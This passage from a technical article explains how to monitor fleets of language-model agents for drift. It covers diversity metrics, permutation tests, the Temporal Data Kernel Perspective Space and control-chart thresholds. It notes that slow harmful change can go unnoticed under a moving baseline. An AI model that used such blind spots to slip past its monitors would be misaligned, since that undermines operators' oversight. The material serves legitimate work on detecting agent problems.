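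The second was a form of reinforcement learning, in which the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-7B, to move away from what the agents had recently said. The distance between runs rose significantly, but the agents were repeating nonsense, which differed from run to run. Distance from the start of the run also rose sharply when the researchers measured it from the first ten rounds. When they measured it from the second ten, the increase was no longer significant, because most of the movement had happened at the beginning.

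| Condition | Distinct words | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | Keeps rising | Levels off | Stays low |
| Temperature of 2 instead of 0 | Far higher | Lower | Far lower |
| Training for diversity | Levels off early | Jumps, then changes little | Higher |

A count of distinct words would have revealed the failed training but made the high temperature look like an improvement, while the distance between runs would have revealed the problem with the high temperature but made the failed training look like an improvement.

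Most of these tests had only three runs per model, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the standard set-up, the standard error of the distance between runs averaged 0.066 with three runs and 0.033 with six. Kong and colleagues also point out that they tried only one or a few versions of each intervention.

Mixing models gave better results in the proposal experiments. When Chen and colleagues replaced three DeepSeek-V3 students with one agent each on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the average score within a topic rose from 2.75 to 3.40, with gains in 19 of 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, the same change had no effect on the scores of student groups but raised those of expert groups by a third. Mixed groups in the long conversations showed no reliable gain. An operator has good reason to try a second model but should measure the effect on its own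 tasks before relying on it.

### Ratios, pools and combined scores

Some summaries mislead even when the underlying data are sound. Chen and colleagues found that the Vendi Score rose from 3.09 with three agents per group to 3.32 with seven, so four extra agents increased diversity by only about 7%. Each score describes 50 proposals by 50 groups, so its maximum is 50, whatever the size of a group. But the researchers also report the score divided by the number of agents, which fell from 1.03 to 0.47. That fall looks like a severe loss of diversity, but it happened because they divided by a larger number. If the score hadn't changed, the ratio would still have dropped to 0.44.

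As with orders, pooling can hide uniform subgroups. If ten departments each send ten identical emails that are unlike any other department's, the Vendi Score is 10 for the fleet but 1 for each department. Something like this may have happened with the research proposals. Across all topics, leader-led groups scored higher than groups without assigned roles (6.9 compared with 5.6), but within topics they scored lower (2.3 compared with 3.1). The reversal isn't certain, because another comparison in the same paper implies a within-topic score of only about 1.7 for groups without roles.

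The level of measurement also affects how diversity appears to change over time. Within a session, the agents' ideas grew further apart from round to round, while the finished proposals from separate sessions stayed similar to one another. An operator who followed only one conversation would conclude that diversity was growing.

Combining several measures into one score also makes changes harder to interpret. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three quantities: how evenly a dialogue covers different themes, how little it repeats phrases, and how much consecutive messages differ. Across 5,760 dialogues between pairs of agents, the score averaged 0.25 for casual conversation, 0.16 for cooperation and 0.15 for competition. A fall in the score doesn't show which of the three parts changed. Two of the parts also have exponents that the researchers estimate from the dialogues,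 so a change in those exponents can move the score too. The score may be useful for comparing models, but for an alarm the company should keep the parts separate.

### A minimum set of measures

These cases suggest four measures that a company should track together:

1. **The Vendi Score** of a fixed number of texts by different agents from the same week, for the fleet and for each large subgroup. It shows how many different things the agents are saying.
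2. **The distance between this week's average embedding and the baseline's.** If all 100 agents switch from polite requests to threats, their emails may be as varied as before, and only this measure will change.
3. **The number of distinct words in a fixed amount of text.** It costs almost nothing and exposes agents that are stuck repeating themselves.
4. **A person's reading of a few randomly chosen texts.** No distance between embeddings separates originality from nonsense.

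The first three measures mean little unless the company always uses the same number of texts of the same length. Suppose every pair of emails has a similarity of 0.9. The Vendi Score is 1.4 for four emails and 2.2 for 100, so a busy week looks more diverse than a quiet one. Dividing the score by the number of emails overcorrects, because the result falls from 0.35 for four emails to 0.02 for 100.

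Text length affects these measurements because a longer text usually covers more, and its embedding averages over all of it. When Kong and colleagues compared whole messages, agents' messages stayed much closer to the conversation's first message than people's did. Adjusting for message length removed between a quarter and a third of that difference. The normalised scores reported above also depend heavily on the set-up. Agents scored about 0.7 on ten 16-token blocks and about 0.25 on twenty 100-token chunks. The models and prompts also differed somewhat, and the gap between the two scores should not be read as a fall in diversity.

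The company could remove greetings and signatures, cut each email to its first 100 tokens, and draw one email from each of 50 randomly chosen agents. It would then compute the measures, repeat the draw 200 times and average the results. Repeating the draw makes the average steadier, but 200 draws from one week's emails still provide evidence about only that week.

The company also has to keep the same version of the embedding model, or recompute its baseline when the model changes. The same student groups' proposals scored 8.1 with OpenAI's model and 5.8 with an open-source one. Before relying on any embedding model, staff can check it by rating the similarity of a few dozen pairs of the fleet's own emails and comparing the ratings with the distances between the emails' embeddings. Kong and colleagues did this for 200 pairs of conversation excerpts, using two language models as raters, and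 found that the similarity ratings fell clearly as the distance grew.

### Interaction or self-repetition

The two research groups disagree about why agents become alike. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the interaction. Their best evidence is that the score changed when they kept the same model and altered only the roles or the order of discussion. In an experiment that varied both the presence of a leader and the temperature, the leader accounted for 42% of the variation in diversity and the temperature for 14%.

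The model also matters. In a standard discussion among experts, GPT-5.1 groups scored 1.66. DeepSeek-V3 groups scored higher, though the paper gives two different values for them, 2.20 and 3.09. Chen and colleagues accept that a model's training may set a limit that no arrangement of the agents can fully overcome.

Kong and colleagues found that interaction may not be necessary. When they ran single agents that received only their own earlier output, the distance from the start rose early and then slowed, as it had in the groups. They also altered the internal activity of a small Llama model to reduce its compliance bias, or eagerness to please, by 58%, but its conversations still converged. They suggest that a model tends to repeat whatever is already common in its context, which makes it more common still. In the Llama model, components that copy earlier sequences became more active as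 conversations went on. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation in one small model.

Both groups could be right, because they measured different things. A model that feeds on its own output might limit how far one conversation moves from its starting point, while the arrangement of the agents affects whether separate conversations end up similar.

If interaction is the main cause, the company should compare its measures before and after every change in which agents read one another's output, and splitting the fleet into separate groups might help. If self-repetition is the main cause, separating the agents won't help, and the company should monitor even agents that work alone and plot diversity against the time since each agent's memory was last cleared. To help tell the two causes apart, it can keep a few agents that receive the same kinds of orders as the others but never read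 their output. If those agents lose just as much diversity, interaction is probably not the main cause.

The long simulations had no outside information, whereas purchasing agents see new prices and replies from suppliers every day. Posts on Moltbook stayed varied, which is some reason to doubt that open systems narrow in the same way. Injecting random material every 30 rounds made the simulated conversations fluctuate but had no lasting effect. However, random material is a poor substitute for information such as a supplier's price increase.

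### When less diversity is a fault

Less diversity is a problem only where a task needs variety or independence. Chen and colleagues compared types of task and found that agents gave fairly uniform answers to physics and policy questions. They consider this uniformity appropriate and warn that forcing variety on such questions may lead agents to make things up.

More diverse proposals can also be lower in overall quality. The expert groups, whose proposals were the least diverse, scored 8.5 out of 10 for overall quality, while the student groups scored 7.9. The students' proposals scored higher on practicality, 8.0 to 6.4. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, the same model that wrote the proposals, so neither difference is very reliable.

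If the company asks its agents for new ways to cut delivery costs, it wants many different suggestions, and a falling Vendi Score means it is paying 100 agents for the ideas of a few. If several agents check the same invoice, the company needs their judgements to be independent. Text diversity is a poor measure of independence because two agents can give differently worded reasons for approving the same fake invoice, so the company should look at their shared errors instead.

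Much of a fleet's work should be uniform, so a drop in diversity can be an improvement. Suppose 100 agents have been describing the company's returns policy to suppliers in a dozen different ways, most of them wrong. After someone corrects the instructions, all 100 describe it correctly and in nearly the same words, and the Vendi Score falls to almost 1.

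## Testing whether the population has changed

If the Vendi Score of the fleet's emails was 8.1 in March and is 7.4 in June, the agents may have become more alike, or unchanged agents may have happened to write a slightly less varied batch. A language model often gives different answers to the same question, so every collective metric varies a little even when the agents haven't changed. The company needs to know whether the difference between two dates is larger than this noise.

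### A permutation test

A permutation test estimates the noise by shuffling the data. Suppose the company asks one agent which of two equal quotes it would accept. The company asks ten times in March and ten times in June, using a fresh copy of the agent each time. The agent picks supplier A twice in March and eight times in June.

1. Compute the real difference, which is six answers.
2. Put all 20 answers in one pile and ignore their dates.
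3. Shuffle the pile, deal ten answers to "March" and ten to "June", and compute the difference again.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

If the agent hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real difference should look like a typical difference after shuffling. Of the 184,756 ways to assign the answers to the dates, 4,252 give a difference of six or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.023. At the usual 5% threshold, the company would conclude that the agent has changed. Using this threshold, it would wrongly conclude this about an unchanged agent at most one time in 20.

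For larger samples, a computer draws perhaps 1,000 random shuffles and counts the real arrangement as one more, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/1,001.

The same procedure works for a Vendi Score, a concentration index or any other metric, as long as the shuffled items would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. Separate answers from copies of one agent meet that condition, but answers from agents that influence one another usually don't.

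### Why 100 agents are not 100 samples

Suppose the company wants to know whether shared memory affects which supplier its agents choose. It runs two test fleets of 100 agents, one with shared memory and one without. In the first, 80 agents choose supplier A, and in the second, 40 do. A permutation test that shuffles the 200 agents between the fleets gives a tiny p-value. But the company has observed only one fleet of each kind. If the agents with shared memory copied one another, all 80 choices may trace back to one agent's arbitrary note, and a second run might have ended with 80 agents choosing supplier B.

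Medical researchers have the same problem when their subjects know one another. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (Lee and Ogburn, 2019) examines the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of one Massachusetts town since 1948. Its participants made up close to a quarter of the town, and thousands of papers have treated them as independent. People who are close in a network tend to be similar because they share traits or pass things on to one another. As with agents' correlated errors, this similarity makes an average less certain than the usual formulas imply.

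Dependence between agents can also produce false associations. If a new email template and a preference for supplier A both spread through the same links between agents, agents with the template will often prefer A too, even though neither causes the other. Across many separate fleets, the association would be positive in some and negative in others, averaging about zero. Lee and Ogburn point out that separate networks can serve as independent clusters. A company with ten regional fleets that exchange nothing could therefore count each fleet as one observation, although an update to a shared model would still affect all ten.

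Zheng, Luo and Luu applied this rule to language models in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026). Eight copies of one Qwen model received private briefings and talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. Each copy filled in an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the talks. Other groups received the same briefings but never talked.

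In one of the two scenarios, the average change in answers was larger in all eight groups that talked than in any of the five that didn't. There are 1,287 ways to choose which five of the 13 groups to label as silent, and the real labelling gives the largest difference between talking and silent groups, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

The result can depend on whether a test counts agents or groups. In the other scenario, the researchers also compared the groups that had briefings and conversations with three groups that had neither. The average difference was the same either way, but the p-value was 0.002 when they counted agents and 0.0545 when they counted groups. Dependence between agents explains at most part of that gap, because the two analyses used different tests and three groups can't provide much evidence.

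The study contains little direct evidence that talking made the agents' changes correlated. Within groups, the estimated correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and the highest value came from agents that never talked. Agents did change more after a conversation, but those that wrote alone for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of that extra change, which fits the self-repetition explanation for why agents become alike. Counting whole groups rather than individual agents is still the safer default, because nobody knows the correlation in advance and even a tiny one matters in a large fleet.

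#### When there is only one fleet

A company can't rerun its working fleet, but it can test for change over time by shuffling the dates of its samples. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, sampled posts from Moltbook on a schedule throughout April and May 2026 and compared the samples' real order with shuffled orders. Consecutive samples had more similar vocabulary in the real order than in the shuffled ones. Several other apparent patterns failed such checks, so the checks are worth running before anyone tries to explain a pattern.

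Similarity between consecutive samples can also cause false positives. If a metric rises and falls slowly, its values on neighbouring dates aren't interchangeable, and a test that shuffles single days will often find a significant difference between two months. Shuffling whole weeks reduces the problem, but there are only 70 ways to split eight weeks into two groups of four, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/70, or about 3%.

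The company can instead test whether these particular agents answer differently now than they did in March. This narrower question requires only independent answers from each agent on each date. The company can get those from fresh copies of each agent, even if the agents have been influencing one another for months.

### The Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space

Bridgeford and Helm presented a method for this narrower question at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They call it the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space. It needs only the agents' answers, so it also works on agents whose model and memory the tester can't inspect. It has five steps:

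1. Put the same questions to every agent on every date, and repeat each question several times.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding and average the embeddings of the repeats. Each agent then has one table per date, with one row of numbers per question.
3. Compute the distance between every two tables, across all agents and dates.
4. Place each table as a point on a map with only a few dimensions, so that distances on the map match the distances between tables as closely as possible.
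5. Test whether the points moved between two dates.

If $\bar X_a$ is the table for one combination of agent and date, and $\bar X_b$ the table for another, the distance in step 3 is

$$D_{ab} = \sqrt{\sum_{m,k}\big(\bar X_{a,mk}-\bar X_{b,mk}\big)^2},$$

where m runs over the questions and k over the numbers in an embedding. Step 4 looks for points z that minimize

$$\sum_{a,b}\big(\lVert z_a-z_b\rVert - D_{ab}\big)^2.$$

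This is like drawing a map of a country from a table of distances between its cities. The agents' positions on every date have to go on the same map. If the company drew separate maps for March and June, one could be rotated relative to the other, and an agent's positions on the two would not be comparable.

Other agents help determine the map even if the company wants to test only one. In Bridgeford and Helm's simulations, the test detected a change in an agent 55% of the time with two agents in the population and 90% of the time with 100.

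#### Testing one agent

The agent-level test measures how far an agent's point moved between two dates. To estimate how far it would move by chance, the test pools the agent's repeated answers to each question from both dates, reassigns them to the dates at random, and places the two new averages on the original map. It repeats this shuffle many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two points are at least as far apart as the real ones. Without repeated answers, there would be nothing to shuffle, and the company couldn't tell a change from ordinary variation.

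The test raises too many false alarms because it uses the same answers to build the map and to compute the result. In simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged between 5% and 10% of unchanged agents. Bridgeford and Helm also offer a variant that builds the map from half the repeats and runs the test on the other half. With 20 repeats, this cut false alarms from 7% to about 5%, but it also cut the share of changed agents detected from 91% to 78%. With 50 repeats, that share fell only from 97% to 94%.

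#### Testing the group

The group-level test asks whether the whole cloud of points has changed. It uses the energy distance,

$$\delta = 2B - W_1 - W_2.$$

B is the average distance between one agent's point on the first date and a different agent's point on the second. $W_1$ is the average distance between different agents' points on the first date, and $W_2$ is the same average for the second date. If the two clouds have the same position and shape, the three averages are about equal and δ is close to zero.

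Suppose the map is a line, with half the agents at 0 and half at 10 in March, and all of them at 5 in June. B is 5, $W_1$ is about 5 and $W_2$ is 0, so δ is about 5. The average position is 5 in both months, so a test that compared averages would miss the convergence.

To get a p-value, the test tosses a coin for each agent to decide whether to swap its two dates, recomputes δ, and repeats this many times. Swapping within agents keeps each agent's two points together, so permanent differences between agents don't count as change. The test also reuses the distances on the map, so it takes far less computation than testing every agent. In simulations, its false alarm rate stayed close to 5%, and it detected a change about half the time with 10 agents and over 95% of the time with 80.

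### COVID-19 and the simulated Congress

Bridgeford and Helm tried both tests on the 99 agents that imitated members of Congress. They questioned the agents on 14 dates, at the end of the first and third quarters of each year from 2018 to 2024. They used 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate) and asked every question 25 times. For each question, an agent received the two most relevant tweets its member had posted by that date, while the underlying model stayed the same throughout.

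The 14 dates give 13 steps between consecutive dates. The researchers ranked the steps by how far the agents moved on average and checked whether the largest movements came closest to April 2021, the middle of the first two years of the pandemic.

| Questions | Correlation with closeness to April 2021 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

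A Kendall's tau of 0.51 means that in about three quarters of pairs of steps, the step nearer to April 2021 has the larger movement. The p-values concern only this timing pattern. The agents' answers changed on all three topics, including sweets, but only the public-health changes clearly clustered around the pandemic.

The results for politics and public health are closer than they look from the p-values. With 13 steps, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.2, so 0.51 and 0.34 could easily differ by chance. A more direct comparison supports the researchers' interpretation. During the pandemic years, the group-level measure was higher for public health than for the other two topics, and outside those years the difference disappeared.

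The agents never communicated with one another, and each answered alone, using its own member's tweets. But the members debated, replied to one another and followed the same news, so the agents' answers weren't fully independent. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a population responding to a shared event. It doesn't test whether the method can detect agents influencing one another. The map alone also can't show what caused a change, which takes a controlled experiment to establish.

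#### Control questions

Without the questions about sweets, the public-health result would be hard to interpret, because members of Congress may have started to write longer tweets, or tweets on new subjects, and that could affect answers on any topic. A control question is one that general changes like these should affect but the suspected cause shouldn't. The questions about sweets controlled for general changes in the tweets, and those about general politics controlled for ordinary political change.

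If the purchasing company suspects that a note in shared memory favours A, it can ask the agents to choose between equal quotes from A and B and, as a control, to write a complaint about a late delivery. If only the choice of quote changes, the note is a plausible cause. If both responses change, a model update is more likely. The control has to be a task that a model update could affect. "What is 7 times 8?" would be a poor control because an agent will give the same answer before and after most updates.

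The main questions matter just as much, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a set of questions is broad enough. Bridgeford and Helm simulated agents that changed on some or all of 20 questions. When one question in 20 was affected on average, the test flagged 8% of the changed agents, about the same as its false alarm rate. It flagged 93% when all 20 were affected by the same amount, and 92% when one in 20 was affected on average but the change was about 4.5 times as large. Detection depended on the total amount of change, so a few questions about a specific concern can work as well as a long general list.

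The choice of embedding model mattered much less. Four models ranked the 13 steps by size in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.99.

#### What the experiment cost

Each topic required about 3.5 million answers, and generating all three sets with a small model took about 126 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. The researchers accepted the extra false alarms because they judged that fixing them would quadruple the computation. A company that asks 100 agents 20 questions, with 25 repeats, needs 50,000 model calls for each date, while a weekly probe without repeats needs 2,000.

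### Ninety-nine tests at once

If none of 99 agents has changed and the company tests each at the 5% level, it will flag about five on average. The chance that it flags at least one is $1 - 0.95^{99}$, or 99.4%, if the tests are independent. If the real false alarm rate is 10%, it will flag about ten. Testing every agent in the Congress experiment on all 13 steps and three topics takes 3,861 tests, which at the 5% level would produce about 193 false alarms.

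A list of five flagged agents is therefore no evidence that any agent has changed. Bridgeford and Helm looked at the whole distribution of p-values instead. If no agent has changed, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% of them below 0.05. If 30% of them are below 0.05, many agents have probably changed, even if nobody can be sure which ones.

The company needs a stricter threshold to flag individual agents. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for 99 agents. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. But 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so the company needs nearly 2,000 shuffles to be able to flag any agent.

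The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The company sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/99, and flags every agent up to that point. For example, if the 20th-lowest p-value is 0.009, the company flags at least 20 agents, because 0.009 is below 20 × 0.05/99 = 0.0101. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged agents should be false alarms. This suits a company willing to investigate one unchanged agent for every 19 that changed. Both corrections rely on accurate p-values, so the company should use the variant of the agent-level test that splits the repeats.

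### When the two tests disagree

A group test can detect a small shift that many agents share. Suppose each of 100 agents used to choose A in half of its answers and now chooses it in 60%. With one question and 25 repeats per date, a permutation test on each agent would flag only about eight of them, which could easily be mistaken for false alarms. Pooling all the agents gives 2,500 answers per date, and the ten-point rise is then about seven times its standard error.

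Agent tests are better at detecting changes that cancel out. If 50 agents move from 0 to 10 on the map and another 50 move from 10 to 0, every agent has changed but the cloud looks the same, so the group test detects no change. A group test can also miss a drastic change in one agent when the other 99 stay the same, and when it does detect a change, it doesn't show which agents are responsible.

The company could first run the group test on the whole fleet and on a few subgroups chosen in advance, then test individual agents when it needs to identify which ones have changed. It should still test individual agents occasionally when the group test finds nothing.

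A significant result from either test may reflect a trivial change, because with enough repeats the tests will detect even a slight change in wording. The company should check how large the change is and read some of the answers. The change may also be temporary. If a faulty price list pushes all 100 agents towards A on the June test date, the group test counts this as 100 independent changes, and its p-value will be tiny. The agents did answer differently that day, but comparing two dates can't show whether the change will last. A fleet that is supposed to learn will also differ between almost any two dates, which is why Helm and colleagues turned to control charts for continuous monitoring.

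## Choosing baselines and alarm thresholds

A company that checks its fleet every week can't debate whether each new number is unusual. It needs to agree in advance on a rule for when a value should interrupt someone's work, and a control chart provides that rule.

### How a control chart works

Suppose the company tracks supplier A's share of about 100 weekly orders. Over a baseline of several months, the share has a mean μ of 20% and a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points. The chart has a line at the mean and a limit on each side of it:

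$$\mu - k\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + k\sigma.$$

With k = 3, the limits are 5% and 35%, so a share of 36% raises an alarm and a share of 34% doesn't.

If the weekly values follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, 0.27% of them, or about one in 370, fall outside these limits. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the customary false-alarm risk of about two in 1,000 purely arbitrary. A manager willing to accept more or less risk can choose another k.

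The company has to estimate the standard deviation from the variation it observes. If the 100 agents chose independently, A's share would have a standard deviation of 4 points. A correlation of only 0.006 between agents' choices would raise that to 5 points. Limits based on 4 points would then trigger a false alarm in 1.6% of weeks, six times the intended rate.

### How false alarms add up

Even a false alarm rate of 0.27% can produce many false alarms in a large monitoring system because it performs so many checks. The table shows the false alarms to expect from 50 metrics checked daily, and the average time to detect a lasting shift of three standard deviations in one metric.

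| Limits | False alarms per check | False alarms from 50 daily metrics | Checks to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 4.55% | 2.3 a day | 1.2 |
| k = 3 | 0.27% | 0.9 a week | 2.0 |
| k = 4 | 0.006% | 1.2 a year | 6.3 |

These averages hold even if the metrics depend on one another, but the alarms then come in clusters. A's share, the concentration index and the entropy are all calculated from the same orders, so one unusual day can push all three outside their limits, and the three alarms together are little more evidence of drift than one alone.

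Many metrics aren't normally distributed. For counts of rare events that average 0.8, such as wrong orders in a small department, NIST calculates an upper limit of 3.48 at k = 3. The chance of exceeding it is 0.9%, compared with 0.135% for a normal distribution.

Operators often add rules to catch patterns inside the limits, such as eight values in a row on the same side of the mean. A standard set of such rules raises the frequency of false alarms from one in 371 checks to about one in 92, according to the handbook chapter that contains NIST's *What is a Sequential Sampling Plan?*

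### Short baselines and slow fluctuations

All these rates assume that the company knows the true mean and standard deviation. In practice it estimates them, and with a short baseline the estimates can be badly wrong. For a baseline of w independent, normally distributed values, Helm and colleagues give the false alarm rate as

$$P\left(|t_{w-1}| > k\sqrt{\tfrac{w}{w+1}}\right),$$

where $t_{w-1}$ follows Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution when w is small. At k = 3 this comes to 1.9% for ten values, 0.9% for 20, 0.6% for 30 and 0.3% for 200. With a baseline of ten days, 50 daily metrics would produce almost one false alarm a day instead of one a week.

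That is an average over all the baselines the company might have collected, but it has only one. About 12% of ten-value baselines underestimate the standard deviation by 30% or more. A company with such a baseline has limits at 2.1 true standard deviations or less. Assuming it got the mean right, it will see false alarms in at least 3.6% of checks for as long as it keeps those limits. According to Huberts et al. (2019), earlier studies agree that charts with estimated limits vary greatly in performance. Shewhart's rule of thumb, which NIST quotes, was to collect at least 25 samples of four items each before concluding that a process is stable.

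Autocorrelation, the tendency of a value to resemble the one before it, can also make a short baseline understate normal variation. Agents with memory often reorder from last week's supplier, so A's share is likely to rise and fall slowly, and ten weeks may cover only part of one rise. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.8, the variance of ten weekly values is on average only half the true variance.

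Autocorrelation especially affects one common way of setting limits. For metrics with a single value per period, NIST describes estimating the standard deviation by dividing the average absolute difference between neighbouring values by 1.128. Autocorrelation makes those differences small, so the limits are too narrow. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring weeks, the false alarm rate at k = 3 rises from 0.27% to 3.4%, and with 0.8 it rises to 18%. The false alarms also come in runs, because a metric that moves outside the limits tends to stay there. A company with autocorrelated metrics should use the ordinary standard deviation over a baseline long enough to include several rises and falls. It can then check the limits on quiet months left out of the baseline, and widen them if they raise too many alarms.

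### Adding up small deviations

A control chart with limits at k standard deviations judges each value separately. If A's share settles at 25% instead of 20%, most weeks will look unremarkable, although together they are strong evidence of a shift. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard deviations by which this week's value exceeds the baseline mean. The chart tracks

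$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - a)$$

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance a keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. With a = 0.5, three weeks at 25%, 30% and 20% have z values of 1, 2 and 0, so C goes from 0 to 0.5, then 2.0, then 1.5. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects falls.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance to half the shift the operator most wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, a is 0.5, and C grows by an average of 0.5 a week. With h = 5, an alarm takes an average of 10.4 checks, according to NIST, compared with 44 for an ordinary chart at k = 3. With weekly checks, that is about ten weeks instead of ten months. For a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 checks compared with 2.6.

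A cumulative-sum chart detects small shifts faster without producing more false alarms. With these settings, a chart that tracks only rises produces a false alarm about once every 930 checks. For a chart that tracks both rises and falls, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives one every 465 checks, which is still less frequent than the ordinary chart's one every 371.

However, the sum also accumulates any error in the baseline. If the company estimates the mean half a standard deviation too low, then with h = 4 it will get a false alarm about every 27 checks instead of every 336. A mean estimated from ten values is off by at least that much, in either direction, about one time in nine.

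### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one period and stays the same. A moving baseline uses the most recent values, such as the last 30 weeks, so the limits shift at every check. To compare the two on a population that learns, Helm and colleagues first had to reduce the state of the whole population to one number. They started from the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space, the map on which every agent has one point per date, and added two steps:

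1. For every pair of dates, measure how much the cloud of agents' points differs.
2. Place the dates themselves on a line so that the distances between them match those differences as closely as possible.

The chart plots each date's position on the line, which the researchers call the iso-mirror. If January and February differ by 1, February and March by 1, and January and March by 2, the three months can sit at 0, 1 and 2. If all three pairs differ by 1, no arrangement on a line fits, so a single number per month loses information. The number also has no natural unit, and the positive direction is arbitrary. Staff can use it to detect that the population is in an unusual state, but they still have to read the agents' answers to find out what is unusual.

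They made the comparison in their question-and-answer simulation, using the GPT-4o mini agents that replaced old answers with newer ones. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The correct answers to the other ten could change, as with a question about today's weather, and each had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent received updates for only two of these ten questions, and at every step it asked another randomly chosen agent five questions.

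The fixed baseline covered steps 100 to 300. The population's metric then drifted below the lower limit, so the chart repeatedly raised alarms even though the agents were healthy. With a moving baseline of the previous 200 steps, most values stayed within the limits. The moving chart raised several alarms in a row when one agent abruptly started answering most questions wrong.

A moving baseline absorbs any lasting shift. Helm and colleagues prove that once the whole window lies after the shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false alarm rate. The alarms can stop much sooner. Suppose A's share jumps from 20% to 40% and stays there, and the baseline is the previous 30 weeks. In the first week, the upper limit is 35%, so the chart raises an alarm. The new value then enters the baseline and raises both its mean and its standard deviation. The upper limit rises to about 39% in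 the second week and 42% in the third, when a share of 40% no longer raises an alarm. For the same reason, harmful change can go unnoticed if it is slow enough.

A cumulative sum doesn't solve this problem. A moving baseline eventually absorbs the shift here too, and with a fixed baseline, changes from legitimate learning add up until they trigger an alarm.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. They have an argument for fixed and moving baselines but no proof for monitors in general. Even their proof about moving baselines assumes independent readings from an unchanging distribution, and they acknowledge that neither real populations nor their own simulation meets this assumption. The comparison of the two charts also comes from a small population in which every agent could talk to every other.

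The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that has only records of the fleet's past behaviour, because useful learning and harmful change can look the same in those records. It is less convincing for a monitor with outside information. In the simulation, the researchers knew the correct answers, and accuracy clearly distinguished agents with outdated memories from those that kept learning. The researchers expect monitors with access to more data, such as agents' tool calls or memory, to face the same trade-off, but they call this an open question.

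Using the method on a live fleet also requires changing it. The published version computes the map and the line from all dates at once, so today's value can change when next month's answers arrive. A live version has to build the map from a reference period's data and then keep it fixed, so any problem in that period affects every later comparison.

### Where a threshold can come from

#### History

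The fleet's own history shows how much a metric normally varies, but not whether the normal level is acceptable. If a fleet's emails were far less varied than people's from the first day, as in the comparison with Reddit users, its chart would still be stable.

The company also has to decide which past weeks count as normal. NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* describes removing bad observations from the historical data and recomputing the limits before monitoring starts. The company could reasonably remove a week when a supplier's warehouse was closed, but removing a week only because its value was high will make the limits too narrow.

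#### An outside benchmark

NIST distinguishes control limits, which test whether a process is behaving consistently, from specification limits, which test whether the product will work as intended. The company's policy that no supplier should get more than 40% of its business is a specification limit. A rise in supplier A's share from 20% to 36% would raise an alarm on the control chart without breaking the policy. If A's share had always been about 45%, the control chart would raise no alarm, although the company would be breaking its policy every week. The company needs both kinds of limit. The cheapest acceptable quote is a similar benchmark for prices, and the correct answer is one for accuracy.

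#### Simulated faults

The company can also choose a threshold by testing how quickly each candidate detects a simulated change. It could copy last year's records, pick a random week, reassign 15 of the 100 orders to A from then on, and count the weeks until the chart raises an alarm. Repeating this several hundred times with different starting weeks would show the typical delay for each value of k. This is more reliable than a formula that assumes normally distributed data, because the copied records contain the fleet's real fluctuations.

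This approach covers only the faults that someone thought to simulate. Altered records don't show how agents would react to one another after a fault. The company can study those reactions in a small test fleet, but a threshold set using ten agents may not suit a fleet of 100, especially if the critical group size lies between those two sizes.

#### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

The speaker in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture says three standard deviations is not a special threshold and advises setting limits based on what false alarms and misses cost. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics program, similarly lists economic design as one way to set limits for a cumulative-sum chart.

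For one metric checked weekly, moving the limits from k = 3 to k = 2 adds about 2.2 false alarms a year but detects a shift of three standard deviations 0.8 weeks sooner on average. For a shift that happens once a year, the narrower limits are justified if detecting it a week sooner is worth investigating more than about 2.7 false alarms. For a shift that happens once in ten years, that number rises to 27.

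Nobody knows these costs and frequencies exactly, but rough figures are often enough to choose between k = 2 and k = 3. The time available for investigations also matters. If staff can examine one alarm a week and the limits produce two a day, they will learn to ignore alarms.

### The Agent Stability Index

Some thresholds come from none of these sources, because someone has simply chosen a number. The Agent Stability Index, which Rath proposed in January 2026, is an example. It combines 12 measures in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

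| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Choice, order and settings of tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, efficiency of handoffs, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of output, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

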